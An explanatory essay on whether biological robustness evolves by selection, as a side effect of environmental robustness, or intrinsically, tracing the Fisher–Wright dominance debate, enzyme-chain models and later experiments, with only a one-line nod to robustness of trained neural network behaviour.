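# Is biological robustness selected for, or a byproduct? The evolutionary debate and its bearing on trained safety behaviour

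## What is robustness, and what are the three explanations of it?

Biological robustness is the persistence of a trait despite disturbances to the organism. In baker's yeast, a well-known case, up to half of complete gene knockouts hardly affect how well the cells grow in the laboratory, because other genes make up for the loss. De Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003) began from this figure in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* and asked whether such robustness is an accident or a product of natural selection. Biologists still disagree. Some think that selection favoured resistance to mutation for its own sake. Others think that this resistance arose as a side effect of protection against heat, hunger and other outside disturbances. Still others think that it follows from the way living systems are built. A similar question arises for artificial neural networks, whose trained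 behaviour may or may not survive later changes to the network.

The debate uses several terms from genetics. An organism's genotype is the set of gene variants it carries. Its phenotype is the set of measurable traits that result from those genes, from the fold of a protein to the shape of a wing. Fitness is how well a genotype survives and reproduces compared with others. A mutation is a heritable change in the genotype. Genetic drift is change in the frequency of gene variants through chance alone, and it is strongest in small populations. Epistasis means that the effect of one gene variant depends on which variants the organism carries elsewhere in its genome.

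Because of epistasis, a mutation that has no effect in one genome can have a large effect in another. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, give an example from the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Two of its genes restrain the growth signal that shapes the vulva, the egg-laying organ. Worms that lack either gene develop a normal pattern of cells, while worms that lack both assign too many cells to the vulva. So each gene has a function, but the system can tolerate the loss of either one.

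### Robust to what?

Félix and Wagner argue that a discussion of robustness makes sense only if it names the trait and the disturbance. Mutational robustness is how little a phenotype changes when the genotype mutates. Environmental robustness is how little it changes under disturbances that offspring do not inherit. These include outside conditions, such as temperature or salinity, and random noise inside the body, such as variation in the number of molecules in a cell. Noise is enough to give identical twins different fingerprints. The worm's vulva resists it much better. Among genetically identical worms in standard conditions, the vulva's cell pattern goes wrong in about one animal in a thousand, or fewer.

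Protection against one kind of disturbance may not help with another. A nest helps shelter an animal's young from bad weather, but it is unlikely to stabilise the chemistry inside an embryo. A constant phenotype is also not always an advantage. Where the best phenotype differs between environments, de Visser and colleagues expect selection to favour plasticity, a phenotype that changes with conditions.

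For a trait that varies by degree, such as body size, the usual measure of mutational robustness is 1/Vm, where Vm is the mutational variance. Vm is the average of (z − z̄)² over new mutations, where z is the value of the trait in a mutant and z̄ is the average over all mutants. Similarly, the measure of environmental robustness is 1/Ve, where Ve is the variance that environmental disturbance produces. Hermisson and Wagner, in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, caution that when most mutations push the trait in the same direction, the variance misses the shift that the mutants share, and the average size of the effect is a better measure. They also distinguish robustness from the mutation rate, because an organism that copies its DNA more accurately has fewer mutations, but each does as much damage as before.

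Ve is fairly easy to estimate, since a researcher can raise genetically identical animals and measure how much they differ. Vm takes longer to estimate, usually through a mutation-accumulation experiment. The researcher keeps many separate lines and lets only one or two randomly chosen individuals per line breed in each generation, so selection has little chance to remove harmful mutations. Félix examined the vulva in worm lines kept this way for 400 generations and found that errors had become more common in most of them than in the original strain.

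For other traits, which are either present or absent, the simplest measure is the share of mutations that are neutral, meaning that they leave the phenotype unchanged. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* (2025) uses a similar measure in an experiment on a gene for a fluorescent protein. After a round of artificial mutation, 73.7% of the variants with one copy of the gene had lost their fluorescence, compared with 59% of those with two copies. The second figure is close to the 55% (0.74 × 0.74) expected if each copy fails independently with a probability of about 0.74.

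The two kinds of measure can disagree. A genotype in which nine out of ten mutations have no effect and the tenth has a drastic one can have the same Vm as a genotype in which every mutation has a moderate effect, yet its share of neutral mutations is far higher. Results also depend on the test conditions. De Visser and colleagues warn that a yeast knockout with no visible effect in the laboratory may have a large effect in the wild.

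### Canalisation

The idea that evolution might produce robustness predates all these measurements. In 1942 the British embryologist Conrad Waddington proposed that development arrives at the same phenotype despite minor genetic differences, and called this canalisation. The Russian biologist Ivan Schmalhausen developed a similar view in a 1949 book. Both thought that robustness itself is favoured by stabilising selection, which acts against departures in either direction from a trait's best value.

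Waddington's best-known evidence came from fruit flies. In work published in 1953, he exposed pupae to a heat shock, and about 40% of the adults emerged with a gap in one of the small cross-veins of the wing, a defect that untreated flies do not normally show. He bred from the affected flies, repeated the treatment over generations, and eventually had flies that developed the gap without a heat shock. He inferred that the stock had carried the relevant gene variants all along. He thought canalisation had hidden them until the heat pushed development beyond the range that canalisation can buffer. In similar experiments, highly inbred flies, which have almost no genetic variation to reveal, did not respond to selection, which supports the claim that the variants were already present. It is harder to judge whether this result also supports canalisation, as the discussion of the reference state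 below explains.

### The three hypotheses

Interest in canalisation faded in the 1970s and 1980s and returned with molecular genetics. After a 2002 workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, de Visser and 18 co-authors wrote a paper that sorts the explanations of mutational robustness into three classes. These classes correspond to positions that Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright took in a dispute that began in the 1920s over why most harmful mutations are recessive.

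The adaptive hypothesis is that mutational robustness evolved because it reduces the harm mutations do. Almost any mutation that affects a well-adapted trait makes it worse, so selection should favour a mechanism that shrinks the effects of mutations, provided the mechanism does not lower fitness too much in other ways.

Under the congruent hypothesis, mutational robustness evolves as a side effect of selection for robustness to the environment. Organisms constantly meet heat, cold and internal noise, so selection favours mechanisms that protect against them, and these mechanisms can also soften the effects of mutations. This is plausible because, for typical traits, the variance that new mutations add in one generation is only about a thousandth to a hundredth of the environmental variance.

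According to the intrinsic hypothesis, traits can become robust without selection for robustness of any kind. Selection improves the trait itself, and a trait that works well is necessarily, or at least probably, hard for mutations to disrupt.

Later authors define the last category in different ways. For de Visser and colleagues, intrinsic robustness is a by-product of adaptation, so natural selection still plays a part. *Mechanisms of mutational robustness in transcriptional regulation* puts by-products of other adaptations, such as environmental robustness, in one class and robustness that comes from biophysics or non-adaptive forces in another. Félix and Wagner describe "robustness for free", which exists simply because there are astronomically many ways to build the same trait. In all three accounts, robustness itself was not selected for, but the accounts differ on whether it required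 selection for something else.

De Visser and colleagues also offer a picture that makes the three claims easier to compare. Take a network of genes whose behaviour depends on a number of quantities, such as the concentration of an enzyme or the speed at which a molecule diffuses. Each combination of values is a point on a map, and height on the map is fitness. The combinations that make the network work form a high plateau, and past its edge the network fails. Some parts of the plateau are wide and others narrow. (Where genotypes are separate sequences and not points on a continuous map, the counterpart of such a plateau is a neutral network, a set of equally fit genotypes connected by single mutations.)

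The width of a region affects how often mutations carry a genotype out of it. Suppose a mutation moves a genotype along one axis by a random amount, anywhere up to one unit in either direction. On a strip half a unit wide, three quarters of mutations carry the genotype over an edge, wherever on the strip it starts. Where the nearest edge is more than one unit away, no single mutation does. Genotypes in both places are equally fit, so the difference shows up only in their mutated offspring.

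If the adaptive hypothesis is right, most of the plateau is narrow. A population will probably first reach a narrow part, where its trait works but breaks easily, and selection then moves it towards the wide parts. If the intrinsic hypothesis is right, the plateau is wide nearly everywhere, so any population that reaches it is robust from the beginning. The congruent hypothesis adds environmental disturbance, which makes genotypes near an edge fail some of the time. The genotypes that keep working lie well inside the plateau, where mutations also do little harm.

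In this picture, adaptive robustness should build up after a trait has reached its best value and stayed there, while intrinsic robustness should appear as the trait improves. A biologist who sees only the end result, a population in the middle of a wide region, cannot tell which happened.

### Favoured traits and traits that come along

The three hypotheses rely on a distinction that applies to evolution generally. Selection favours some traits because they help their carriers leave more offspring, while other traits spread only because they are tied to a favoured one. For example, selection favoured haemoglobin because it transports oxygen, and human blood is red only because haemoglobin happens to be red.

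Hermisson and Wagner turn this distinction into a test that compares a genotype with its mutational neighbours that have the same phenotype and are at least as fit. If mutations change its phenotype less than they change those of the neighbours, its robustness is adaptive, since no advantage in the trait itself can explain the difference. If it is no more robust than the neighbours, but more robust than ancestors with a different phenotype, its robustness is intrinsic. To separate out congruence, the comparison is further limited to neighbours that are equally sensitive to the environment. The test is clear in principle, but it requires measurements on a whole neighbourhood of genotypes, and sometimes on ancestors that no longer exist.

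Computer models make the comparison easier because the modeller decides what selection rewards. In *The variability of evolvability* (2025), simulated gene networks evolved in either a constant or a changing environment. The networks from changing environments became more robust to random mutation, although the model never selected directly for robustness. This lack of direct selection does not rule out the adaptive hypothesis, under which robust lineages gain only because more of their mutated offspring still function. The comparison with the constant runs is more informative, because it suggests that the changing environment caused the extra robustness.

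More than one of these hypotheses can hold, even for a single trait. A plateau can be fairly wide everywhere and still have edges, so a population can start with some robustness without selection for it and gain more by moving away from the edges. Environmental and mutational disturbances also have overlapping effects on a cell. Félix and Wagner point out that conditions which make a protein break down faster can have much the same effect as a mutation that makes the cell produce less of it, and a mechanism that copes with one will often cope with the other. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness*, a 2020 paper on metabolic networks, considers a combination of the hypotheses more likely than any single mechanism.

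*Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* advances that view but still describes the origin of genetic robustness as strongly debated. How much each process contributes, and to which traits, remains in dispute.

### More robust than what?

"Robust" is a comparative word, like "tall". The yeast figure shows that many knockouts do little harm in the laboratory, but it does not show that yeast is unusually robust, because it gives no baseline for comparison. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* (2008) makes the same point about living things in general, noting that biologists often do not know how much robustness would be normal.

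The natural way to test whether robustness evolved is to compare an organism with its ancestor from before any robustness evolved, but that ancestor is usually gone. Researchers have instead compared different traits in the same species, with mixed success. Stephen Stearns and co-workers inserted mobile pieces of DNA into fruit-fly genomes and found that the insertions caused less variation in traits that matter more for fitness, which they took as a sign of evolved robustness. David Houle replied that the traits may depend on different numbers of genes, in which case random insertions would hit some traits more often than others. Researchers can't rule that out without knowing how sensitive each trait used to be.

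The same gap weakens the evidence from Waddington's flies. Hermisson and Wagner consider a shock that changes which genes influence a trait without increasing their number. Over many generations, stabilising selection has removed variants of the genes that influence the trait under normal conditions, while variants of other genes have accumulated without visible effect. After the shock, some of those other genes begin to influence the trait, so the population becomes more variable even if a new mutation has no larger effect than before. They calculate that this could account for all the classic results, given enough variation in how genes interact. Hidden variation, which canalisation would be expected to produce, might therefore also appear without it.

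A better test introduces new mutations, which selection has not yet filtered, and compares their effects with and without the supposed buffer. *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness* (2013) applied this test to a yeast protein that helps package DNA. The protein altered the effects of many new mutations without making the cells more robust to them overall. According to the paper, nobody had yet shown that any specific gene product increases robustness to naturally occurring mutations. Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues (2024), in *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability*, still count only a handful of studies on new mutations and list as an open question whether organisms are robust to them at all.

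Laboratory evolution makes the ancestor available, so microbiologists can measure the original strain alongside its descendants, though even thousands of generations may be too few for much robustness to evolve. Observed robustness can also be compared with the level that theory predicts without selection for it. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) discusses a mathematical argument that this level may already be high, because random mutations tend to produce phenotypes similar to the original, and the most similar phenotype is the original itself. If so, an organism whose phenotype is unchanged by half of its mutations might be no more robust than expected without selection.

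## Why are most harmful mutations recessive?

The three hypotheses first arose in a debate about dominance, which de Visser and colleagues treat as robustness at the level of a single gene. Most animals and many plants are diploid, meaning they carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Variants of a gene are called alleles. An individual is a homozygote if its two alleles are identical and a heterozygote if they differ. A mutation is recessive when a heterozygote with one mutant and one normal copy does as well as an individual with two normal copies. The normal allele, or wild type, is then dominant, and the phenotype withstands the loss of one of the gene's two working copies.

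Dominance comes in degrees. Let the fitness of a normal homozygote be 1, that of a mutant homozygote 1 − s, and that of a heterozygote 1 − hs. Then s is the loss of fitness from two mutant copies, and h, the dominance coefficient, is the share of that loss that a single copy causes. A completely recessive mutation has h = 0. Real values of h are mostly below 1/2, the value it would have if one faulty copy did half the harm of two. *The molecular basis of genetic dominance*, a 1994 review, reports that over 90% of mutations are recessive to the wild type. Connallon and Chenoweth (2019), in *Dominance reversals and the maintenance of genetic variation for fitness*, give an average h of roughly 1/4 for harmful mutations, with lower values for those that kill or sterilise.

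### Fisher's modifiers

Ronald Fisher thought that natural selection had made harmful mutations recessive. Fisher (1928), in *The Possible Modification of the Response of the Wild Type*, started from genes with several known mutant alleles, such as the one behind the albino series of coat colours in guinea pigs. The wild type is dominant to each mutant allele, but an animal with two different mutant alleles is usually intermediate between the two mutant homozygotes. Dominance therefore looked like a special property of the wild type. But today's wild-type alleles must have begun as mutations too, so if they were not dominant when they arose, something must have made them dominant later.

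Fisher's explanation is the adaptive hypothesis applied to one gene. He proposed that harmful mutations become recessive through slow changes in the rest of the genome. The same mutation recurs over the history of a species, and each time it puts heterozygotes at a disadvantage. An allele of another gene that makes these heterozygotes more normal, called a modifier, will leave more descendants. Over enough time, modifiers could accumulate until heterozygotes were as fit as the wild type.

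Fruit fly breeders had already seen something similar in mutant stocks, which came to look less abnormal after several generations in the laboratory. When the breeders crossed these flies with unrelated normal stock and recovered the mutants by inbreeding, much or all of the abnormality returned. The mutant gene itself had not changed, so other genes must have reduced its effect.

Fisher also reported evidence that did not fit his theory. Geneticists knew of six mutations that change the eye colour of flies with the "eosin" mutation but have no visible effect on normal flies. Five of the six were recessive, yet selection could hardly have made them so, because their effects appear only in a rare mutant. So some mutations seem to be recessive from the start.

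How much opportunity selection has depends on how common heterozygotes are. Let k be the mutation rate, v the viability of heterozygotes relative to the wild type, and p the frequency of the mutant allele. Mutation adds about k to this frequency in each generation and selection removes about p(1 − v), so the frequency settles where

p(1 − v) = k.

If the mutation rate k is one in a million and heterozygotes are 1% less viable than normal, the mutant gene's frequency p is one in ten thousand. About one individual in 5,000 is a heterozygote, and only one in a hundred million is a mutant homozygote. Selection on modifiers therefore depends almost entirely on their effects in heterozygotes. Because heterozygotes are so rare, a change that would take one generation in a population of heterozygotes takes about 5,000 generations in nature. Fisher thought evolution had had enough time for this.

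### Wright's objection

Sewall Wright independently did much the same calculation in 1929 but drew the opposite conclusion, because the benefit of a modifier is so small. Heterozygotes make up a share 2p of the population and each loses 1 − v in fitness, so the average loss is 2p(1 − v), which equals 2k by the equation above. A modifier can prevent no more harm than this, so even a perfect one, which restores every heterozygote to full health, starts out with an advantage of only about two in a million. A more damaging mutation does not raise this figure, because selection keeps heterozygotes rarer in proportion.

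Drift outweighs an advantage this small except in very large populations. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs drift only if the advantage is greater than about 1/(2N), where N is the long-term number of breeding individuals. For an advantage of two in a million, N has to exceed 250,000. Geneticists usually estimate N at about 10,000 for humans. Fruit fly populations are probably large enough, but even without drift, an allele with a steady advantage of two in a million would take about 4.6 million generations to rise from 1% of the population to 99%.

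Fisher (1929), in *The Evolution of Dominance; Reply to Professor Sewall Wright*, accepted that the modifier's advantage is of the order of the mutation rate, but corrected one detail. Wright had the advantage never exceeding 2k and shrinking as the modifier spreads. It grows instead, because the heterozygotes that the modifier protects survive and become more common, so the modifier acts in more individuals.

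Fisher considered another part of Wright's criticism more serious. Wright argued that a modifier is also under selection for other reasons, and that this selection may be thousands of times stronger than the benefit to a few heterozygotes. In that case the benefit would never decide whether the modifier spreads, however long the process lasted. Fisher compared the benefit to wind blowing along a railway, which does not gather the wagons at the downwind end. He replied that Wright had offered a conjecture and no proof. He argued that some modifiers must be almost neutral in every other respect, so a slight benefit could make them spread.

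Neither Ronald Fisher nor Sewall Wright had an experiment that could settle the question. The University of British Columbia's *The Debate over Dominance* quotes the historian William Provine as saying that a bitter exchange about it in 1934 permanently ended their correspondence.

### The enzyme curve and the safety margin

Wright explained recessivity by how enzymes work in series, without needing modifiers. Many genes code for enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and a cell makes most of its products by passing molecules through a series of them. The rate at which material moves through the series is its flux. As the activity of one enzyme increases, the flux rises steeply at first and then levels off, because the other steps begin to limit it. A heterozygote with half the normal activity therefore has much more than half the normal flux. If selection for high flux has brought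 the wild type to the flat part of this curve, most mutations will be recessive because of the curve's shape. This is an early form of the intrinsic hypothesis.

J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different reason in 1930 for why the wild type is on the flat part of the curve. An organism with just enough enzyme for normal conditions would fail in unusual ones, so selection favours alleles that produce a surplus. Heterozygotes produce half as much, which is still enough in normal conditions. On this account, dominance is a side effect of selection for the surplus, as in the congruent hypothesis.

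In both accounts, the wild type has more enzyme than it needs, so we cannot decide between them from the fact that most harmful mutations are recessive. Their predictions should differ for a species that has lived in constant conditions for a very long time. If making enzymes takes substantial resources, Haldane's surplus should shrink in that species, while Wright's curve would still apply as long as selection favoured a high flux.

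### Ten enzymes in a chain

Henrik Kacser and James Burns calculated in 1981 how flat the curve should be. They considered a chain of n enzymes, each of which works on the product of the one before. They assumed that each reaction runs at a rate proportional to the amount of its enzyme, and that it speeds up in proportion when more material is available. The steps then behave like electrical resistances in series. If the activities of the enzymes are e₁, e₂ and so on, the flux J is

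J = C / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/eₙ),

where C depends on the conditions at the two ends of the chain. Suppose that every activity equals 1. The sum is n, and the flux is C/n. A heterozygote for a mutation that destroys one enzyme has half of the normal activity at that step. That term becomes 2, the sum becomes n + 1, and the flux falls to C/(n + 1). The heterozygote keeps n/(n + 1) of the normal flux.

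With a single enzyme, the flux falls by half, so there is no dominance. With three enzymes it falls by a quarter, with ten by about 9%, and with a hundred by about 1%. A homozygote for a complete loss of function has no flux, so if fitness is proportional to flux, the dominance coefficient h is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of enzymes.

The formula also implies that milder mutations are less recessive. In a chain of ten enzymes, a mutation that removes a tenth of one enzyme's activity reduces the flux by 1.1% in a homozygote and 0.52% in a heterozygote, so h is about 0.48. For a mutation that destroys the enzyme, h is 0.09.

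Kacser and Burns concluded that dominance is an inevitable property of metabolic pathways and needs no evolutionary explanation. Wright never went that far and thought selection could still modify dominance. De Visser and colleagues cite several biologists who accepted Kacser and Burns's conclusion and five papers, published between 1987 and 2001, that argue against it.

Much of the disagreement concerns the assumption that enzymes can always speed up. When a cell has half the usual amount of an enzyme, material builds up before that step and each remaining enzyme molecule works faster. In the chain of ten, each remaining molecule must work about 1.8 times as fast as before. Real enzymes have a top speed, and an enzyme already running at more than 55% of it could not speed up that much.

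The model also leaves out feedback, in which a pathway's product slows or speeds up an earlier step. Pathways with feedback may oscillate and never reach a steady rate, and their flux can then be quite sensitive to the loss of half of one enzyme. If these pathways still show dominance, selection may have shaped them in a way that allows it, and dominance again needs an evolutionary explanation. Control may also be uneven across the steps. If one slow step accounts for most of the resistance, halving its enzyme nearly halves the flux, although the other enzymes matter even less than in the equal chain.

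Wright's general point about curves does not depend on these details. Vasseur, Fouqueau and colleagues tested it on whole plants in *Nonlinear phenotypic variation uncovers the emergence of heterosis in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2019). They crossed natural strains of thale cress to make 450 hybrids and measured growth rate and fruit number. Both traits followed a curved relationship with plant mass, and the curves were similar in hybrids and parents. These curves accounted for up to 75% of the variation in how far hybrids departed from their parents' average, while the genetic distance between the parents accounted for at most 7%. The hybrids differed from their parents at many genes, so the result supports Wright's point about curves more than any particular account of single mutations.

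### A haploid alga and two species of cress

In 1991 the geneticist H. Allen Orr tested Fisher's theory using the single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas*, which spends nearly all of its life with one copy of each gene. Modifiers gain their advantage in heterozygotes, so a species that almost never has heterozygotes should not be able to evolve dominance in the way Fisher proposed. Geneticists can, however, make diploid *Chlamydomonas* cells in the laboratory. Most of the mutations Orr examined in such cells were recessive, much as in ordinary diploids, and Fisher's mechanism is very unlikely to have produced this result.

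Huber, Durvasula and colleagues (2018), in *Gene expression drives the evolution of dominance*, think Orr's test also refutes Haldane's original model. That seems right if the surplus enzyme is useful because it covers for a mutated copy. But a surplus that is useful in bad weather would help an alga with one copy of each gene as much as one with two, so Orr's test doesn't rule out this version of Haldane's idea.

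Huber and colleagues also estimated dominance in wild plants, which is difficult because h and s are hard to separate. In an outcrossing species, whose members mate with one another, harmful alleles occur mostly in heterozygotes and their frequencies depend on the product hs, whereas in a self-fertilising species most individuals are homozygous and the frequencies depend on s alone. The team therefore combined genetic data from *Arabidopsis lyrata*, which outcrosses, and its self-fertilising relative, thale cress.

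Mutations with more harmful effects turned out to be more recessive. For mutations that reduce a homozygote's fitness by more than 0.1%, the estimated dominance coefficient h was below 0.025, far lower than the average of 1/4 from earlier work. The method has little power to estimate h when the reduction is above 1%, because such mutations rarely last long enough to appear in a sample.

The trend fits the enzyme curve and counts against Fisher's theory. Huber and colleagues read the theory as predicting no link between harm and dominance. But in his 1928 paper, Fisher expected slightly handicapped heterozygotes to become normal first and severely handicapped ones to make no appreciable progress, which suggests a link opposite to the trend.

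Kacser and Burns's theory does not explain all the results either. Mutations in enzyme genes were the most recessive, as the theory predicts. But harmful mutations in genes for structural proteins, which form parts of the cell and do not catalyse reactions, were also recessive. And mutations were less recessive in strongly expressed genes, whose product the cell makes in large amounts, than in other genes.

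Huber and colleagues therefore proposed a more general model, which applies to any protein. Fitness rises with the amount of protein, x, but by less and less, and each unit of protein has a small cost, c. For an essential gene, fitness is

f(x) = x(1 − cx) / (x + m),

where m is the amount that gives half of the maximum benefit, leaving costs aside. The model assumes that selection has brought x to its best value, and h then follows from the effect of halving it. With c = 0.01 and m = 1, the best amount is about 9 units and h is about 0.05. If the cell needs much more of the protein, so that m = 10, the best amount is about 23 units and h rises to about 0.12. This matches the finding that mutations in strongly expressed genes are less recessive.

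The model builds on Haldane's idea but leaves out the environment. Cells make a generous amount of protein because making more improves fitness until the added burden outweighs the benefit. Selection acts on the amount of protein, not on any kind of robustness, so the explanation is intrinsic in de Visser and colleagues' sense. It also works in organisms with one copy of each gene, which agrees with Orr's result.

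Most geneticists now side with Wright or with later versions of his theory. Hussain acknowledges this in *A dominance-assimilated liability model for complex fitness traits* but offers arguments in Fisher's defence.

### Where Fisher's mechanism works

Dominance modifiers exist in the cabbage family. In *Evolution of self-incompatibility in the Brassicaceae*, Durand, Chantreau and colleagues (2020) describe them as the first empirical evidence for the kind of gene Fisher proposed more than 90 years earlier.

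Many plants in this family avoid inbreeding by rejecting their own pollen. A region of the genome called the S-locus contains one gene for a protein on the pollen and another for a receptor in the pistil, the female part of the flower. Each version of the S-locus encodes a matching protein and receptor, and a plant rejects pollen whose protein fits its receptor. The parent plant determines which proteins its pollen carries. If a heterozygous parent put both of its proteins on every grain, plants with a receptor for either one would reject the pollen. If one of the two alleles is silent, only plants with a receptor for the other protein reject the pollen, so it can fertilise more mates.

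Small RNA molecules do the silencing. In *Brassica*, the genus that includes cabbage and turnip, the dominant version of the S-locus produces an RNA 24 nucleotides long that matches the control region of the recessive version's pollen gene. The RNA triggers methylation, a chemical change to the DNA, in that region, which switches the gene off. The dominant version's own pollen gene lacks the matching sequence and stays on. In a wild relative, *Arabidopsis halleri*, researchers studied six versions of the locus, ranked from most dominant to most recessive, and found 17 of these small RNAs. The RNAs from the most dominant versions match a wider range of targets, although those versions do not have more RNAs than the others.

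Wright's objection fails here because heterozygotes are common. Few plants reject a rare pollen type, so selection favours rare alleles and maintains many alleles in the population. A sample from one population typically contains 10 to 35. If ten equally common alleles combined at random, nine plants in ten would be heterozygotes, compared with one in 5,000 in Fisher's example.

The benefit to each heterozygote is also large. Suppose there are ten equally common alleles, every plant has two different ones, and both are active in the pistil. Pollen that carries both of its parent's types is compatible with 62% of plants, compared with 80% for pollen that carries only one. A modifier that silences one allele therefore gives its carrier's pollen over a quarter more potential mates, while a modifier of a rare harmful mutation has an advantage of about two in a million.

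This confirms that selection can act on dominance modifiers, but it does not explain why harmful mutations are recessive. The silenced alleles are functional, and a plant that silences one gains mates but does not reduce the damage that mutations do. Selection keeps harmful mutations rare, so Wright's objection still applies to them.

The objection that harmful alleles are too rare for modifiers of dominance to matter may not apply to alleles that harm only some of their carriers. Connallon and Chenoweth point to alleles that benefit one sex and harm the other, which can remain common enough for modifiers to matter. In Atlantic salmon, for example, an allele that delays maturity, which probably benefits females and harms males, is partly dominant in females and recessive in males. Modifiers could have produced this pattern, but so could the kind of curve Wright described, if the level of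 gene activity that is best for females differs from the level that is best for males. The pattern of dominance alone does not show which was responsible.

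## When can selection favour robustness for its own sake?

Wright's objection to Fisher concerned modifiers that protect a single gene. A buffer is any heritable mechanism that reduces the harm mutations do, and the same calculation applies however many genes it protects. The calculation gives the conditions under which the adaptive hypothesis can hold.

### What a buffer is worth

Suppose that the genes behind a trait acquire, on average, U harmful mutations per individual in each generation, and that each mutation lowers fitness by s. As with a single gene, mutation and selection reach a balance in a large population, here with mutants at a frequency of about U/s. The average loss across the population is

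(U/s) × s = U.

A perfect buffer would prevent all of this loss, so De Visser and colleagues put the advantage of a buffering gene at roughly U, the mutation rate of whatever it protects, minus the fitness lost by carrying the buffer. A buffer that prevents half of the harm has an advantage of about U/2, minus the fitness lost by carrying it.

The harm per mutation, s, cancels out, as it did for dominance modifiers. If U is 0.001 and each mutation reduces fitness by 1%, a tenth of the population carries one and the average loss is 0.1%. If each mutation reduces fitness by 10%, only one individual in a hundred carries one, and the average loss is still 0.1%. So stronger selection on the trait barely increases the advantage of a buffer. Environmental disturbance is different, because selection cannot make heat waves rarer. A trait that matters more to survival should therefore be under stronger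 selection for environmental robustness, but not for mutational robustness.

Even a buffer that does not reduce fitness in other ways has to overcome drift, so the population size N must exceed roughly 1/U. This was difficult for dominance modifiers because their advantage was only about two in a million. A buffer that protects a thousand genes with the same mutation rate has an advantage of up to 0.2%, and at that maximum a population of about 500 is enough. Chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold, are a more promising case for the adaptive hypothesis because a single chaperone can protect many enzymes.

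A trait such as survival depends on many separate systems, and de Visser and colleagues think it very unlikely that one mechanism could buffer all of them. Lenski, Barrick and Ofria (2006), in *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability*, expect selection for robustness to be weaker in larger genomes if a local gain in robustness protects a smaller share of the genome. De Visser and colleagues also cite models in which the genes with the highest mutation rates become robust while mutations in the other genes become more damaging, often leaving the trait as a whole less robust than before.

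The calculation also assumes that the trait has already reached its best value. While the trait is still improving, a buffer may hide helpful mutations along with harmful ones. If helpful mutations are common enough, selection can favour greater sensitivity to mutation instead.

### Sexual and clonal populations

A buffer against mutation gains the full advantage only if it occurs in mutants as often as other genes do. Sexual reproduction makes this happen through recombination, which reshuffles gene variants between genomes in each generation. The buffer does not help the best genotype in the population, and if it has harmful side effects, it makes that genotype worse. It can still spread because selection acts on its average effect across all the genomes that carry it.

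Clonal organisms pass on their whole genome, so a modifier stays in the lineage where it arose. If it only reduces the effects of mutations, the mutants it helps are still less fit than unmutated individuals, and their descendants eventually disappear. Unmutated carriers of the modifier do no better than unmutated individuals without it. The modifier therefore has an advantage only when back mutation returns some of the surviving mutants to the original genotype. De Visser and colleagues conclude that a modifier of this kind that also lowers fitness directly can evolve in a clonal population only if the mutation rate is high and back mutation is substantial.

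A clone benefits more from making mutations completely harmless than from making them milder. In 1966 Motoo Kimura and Takeo Maruyama calculated that the average fitness of a clonal population is exp(−U) times the fitness of its fastest genotype, where U is the mutation rate per genome, whatever the effects of individual mutations. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, point out that this holds only if the fastest genotype has no neutral mutations. They imagine two clones that replicate at the same speed, with a neutral or lethal mutation in half of all offspring. In the first clone, one mutation in ten is neutral, so 55% of offspring are viable. In the second, one in five is neutral, so 60% are viable and the clone grows about 9% faster than the first, as long as its descendants inherit the higher share of neutral mutations.

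Lenski and colleagues cite two computer studies in which sexual populations evolved more robustness to single mutations than asexual ones with the same mutation rate. They suggest that sex keeps exposing each gene to mutant alleles from other genomes, which has much the same effect as a higher mutation rate. When de Visser and colleagues wrote in 2003, it was still unclear how robustness depends on intermediate amounts of recombination.

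### Small populations

In 2002, Krakauer and Plotkin argued that small populations, which the 1/U rule seems to exclude, are where buffers should evolve. The rule assumes that selection keeps mutants at a frequency of about U/s. In a small population, drift can overwhelm selection against mild mutations, and some of them spread to every individual. The loss of fitness then exceeds U, so a buffer can hide more damage.

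If drift has fixed 20 mutations in a population of 100 breeding individuals, and each mutation reduces fitness by 0.1%, together they reduce it by about 2%. A modifier that hides their effects then has an advantage of about 2%, which is enough to outweigh drift in a population of this size, however low the mutation rate.

Selection removes mutants efficiently in a large population, and hiding the effects of their mutations only delays this. Assuming that redundancy itself lowers fitness, Krakauer and Plotkin found that large populations evolve towards what they call antiredundancy, an extreme sensitivity to mutation that kills mutants quickly and keeps the unmutated genotype common. They note that redundancy is common in higher organisms, which have small populations and low mutation rates, and less common in organisms with large populations and high mutation rates. We would expect the reverse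 from the mutation rate alone.

Small populations may also become robust without competition between modifiers. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami used a mathematical model and digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs, to show that small populations evolve genotypes that lose less fitness through drift. They explain that a small population with a fragile genotype accumulates harmful mutations and declines until it reaches a genotype it can maintain. Robust genotypes therefore need not have outcompeted fragile ones.

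### Survival of the flattest

So far the robust type has had the same reproductive speed as its rival, or nearly so. At high mutation rates it can win even if it is much slower. Wilke and Adami model this with two quantities, the speed of replication, σ, and the share of mutations that are lethal, α. Let U now be the average number of mutations of any kind per offspring. If mutations occur at random, the probability that an offspring has no lethal mutation is exp(−αU), so the type grows at the rate

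σ × exp(−αU).

Suppose type A has a speed of 2.0 offspring per generation and 80% of its mutations are lethal. Type B has a speed of 1.8, and 40% of its mutations are lethal. Their growth at different mutation rates is as follows.

| Mutations per offspring (U) | Type A: 2.0 × exp(−0.8U) | Type B: 1.8 × exp(−0.4U) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| 0.26 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.47 |
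| 1 | 0.90 | 1.21 |

The two types are equal when U = ln(2.0/1.8) / (0.8 − 0.4), which is about 0.26. Above that rate, B outcompetes A. At a rate of 0.5, the ratio of B to A grows more than a hundredfold in 50 generations, and at a rate of 1, A would die out even without a competitor.

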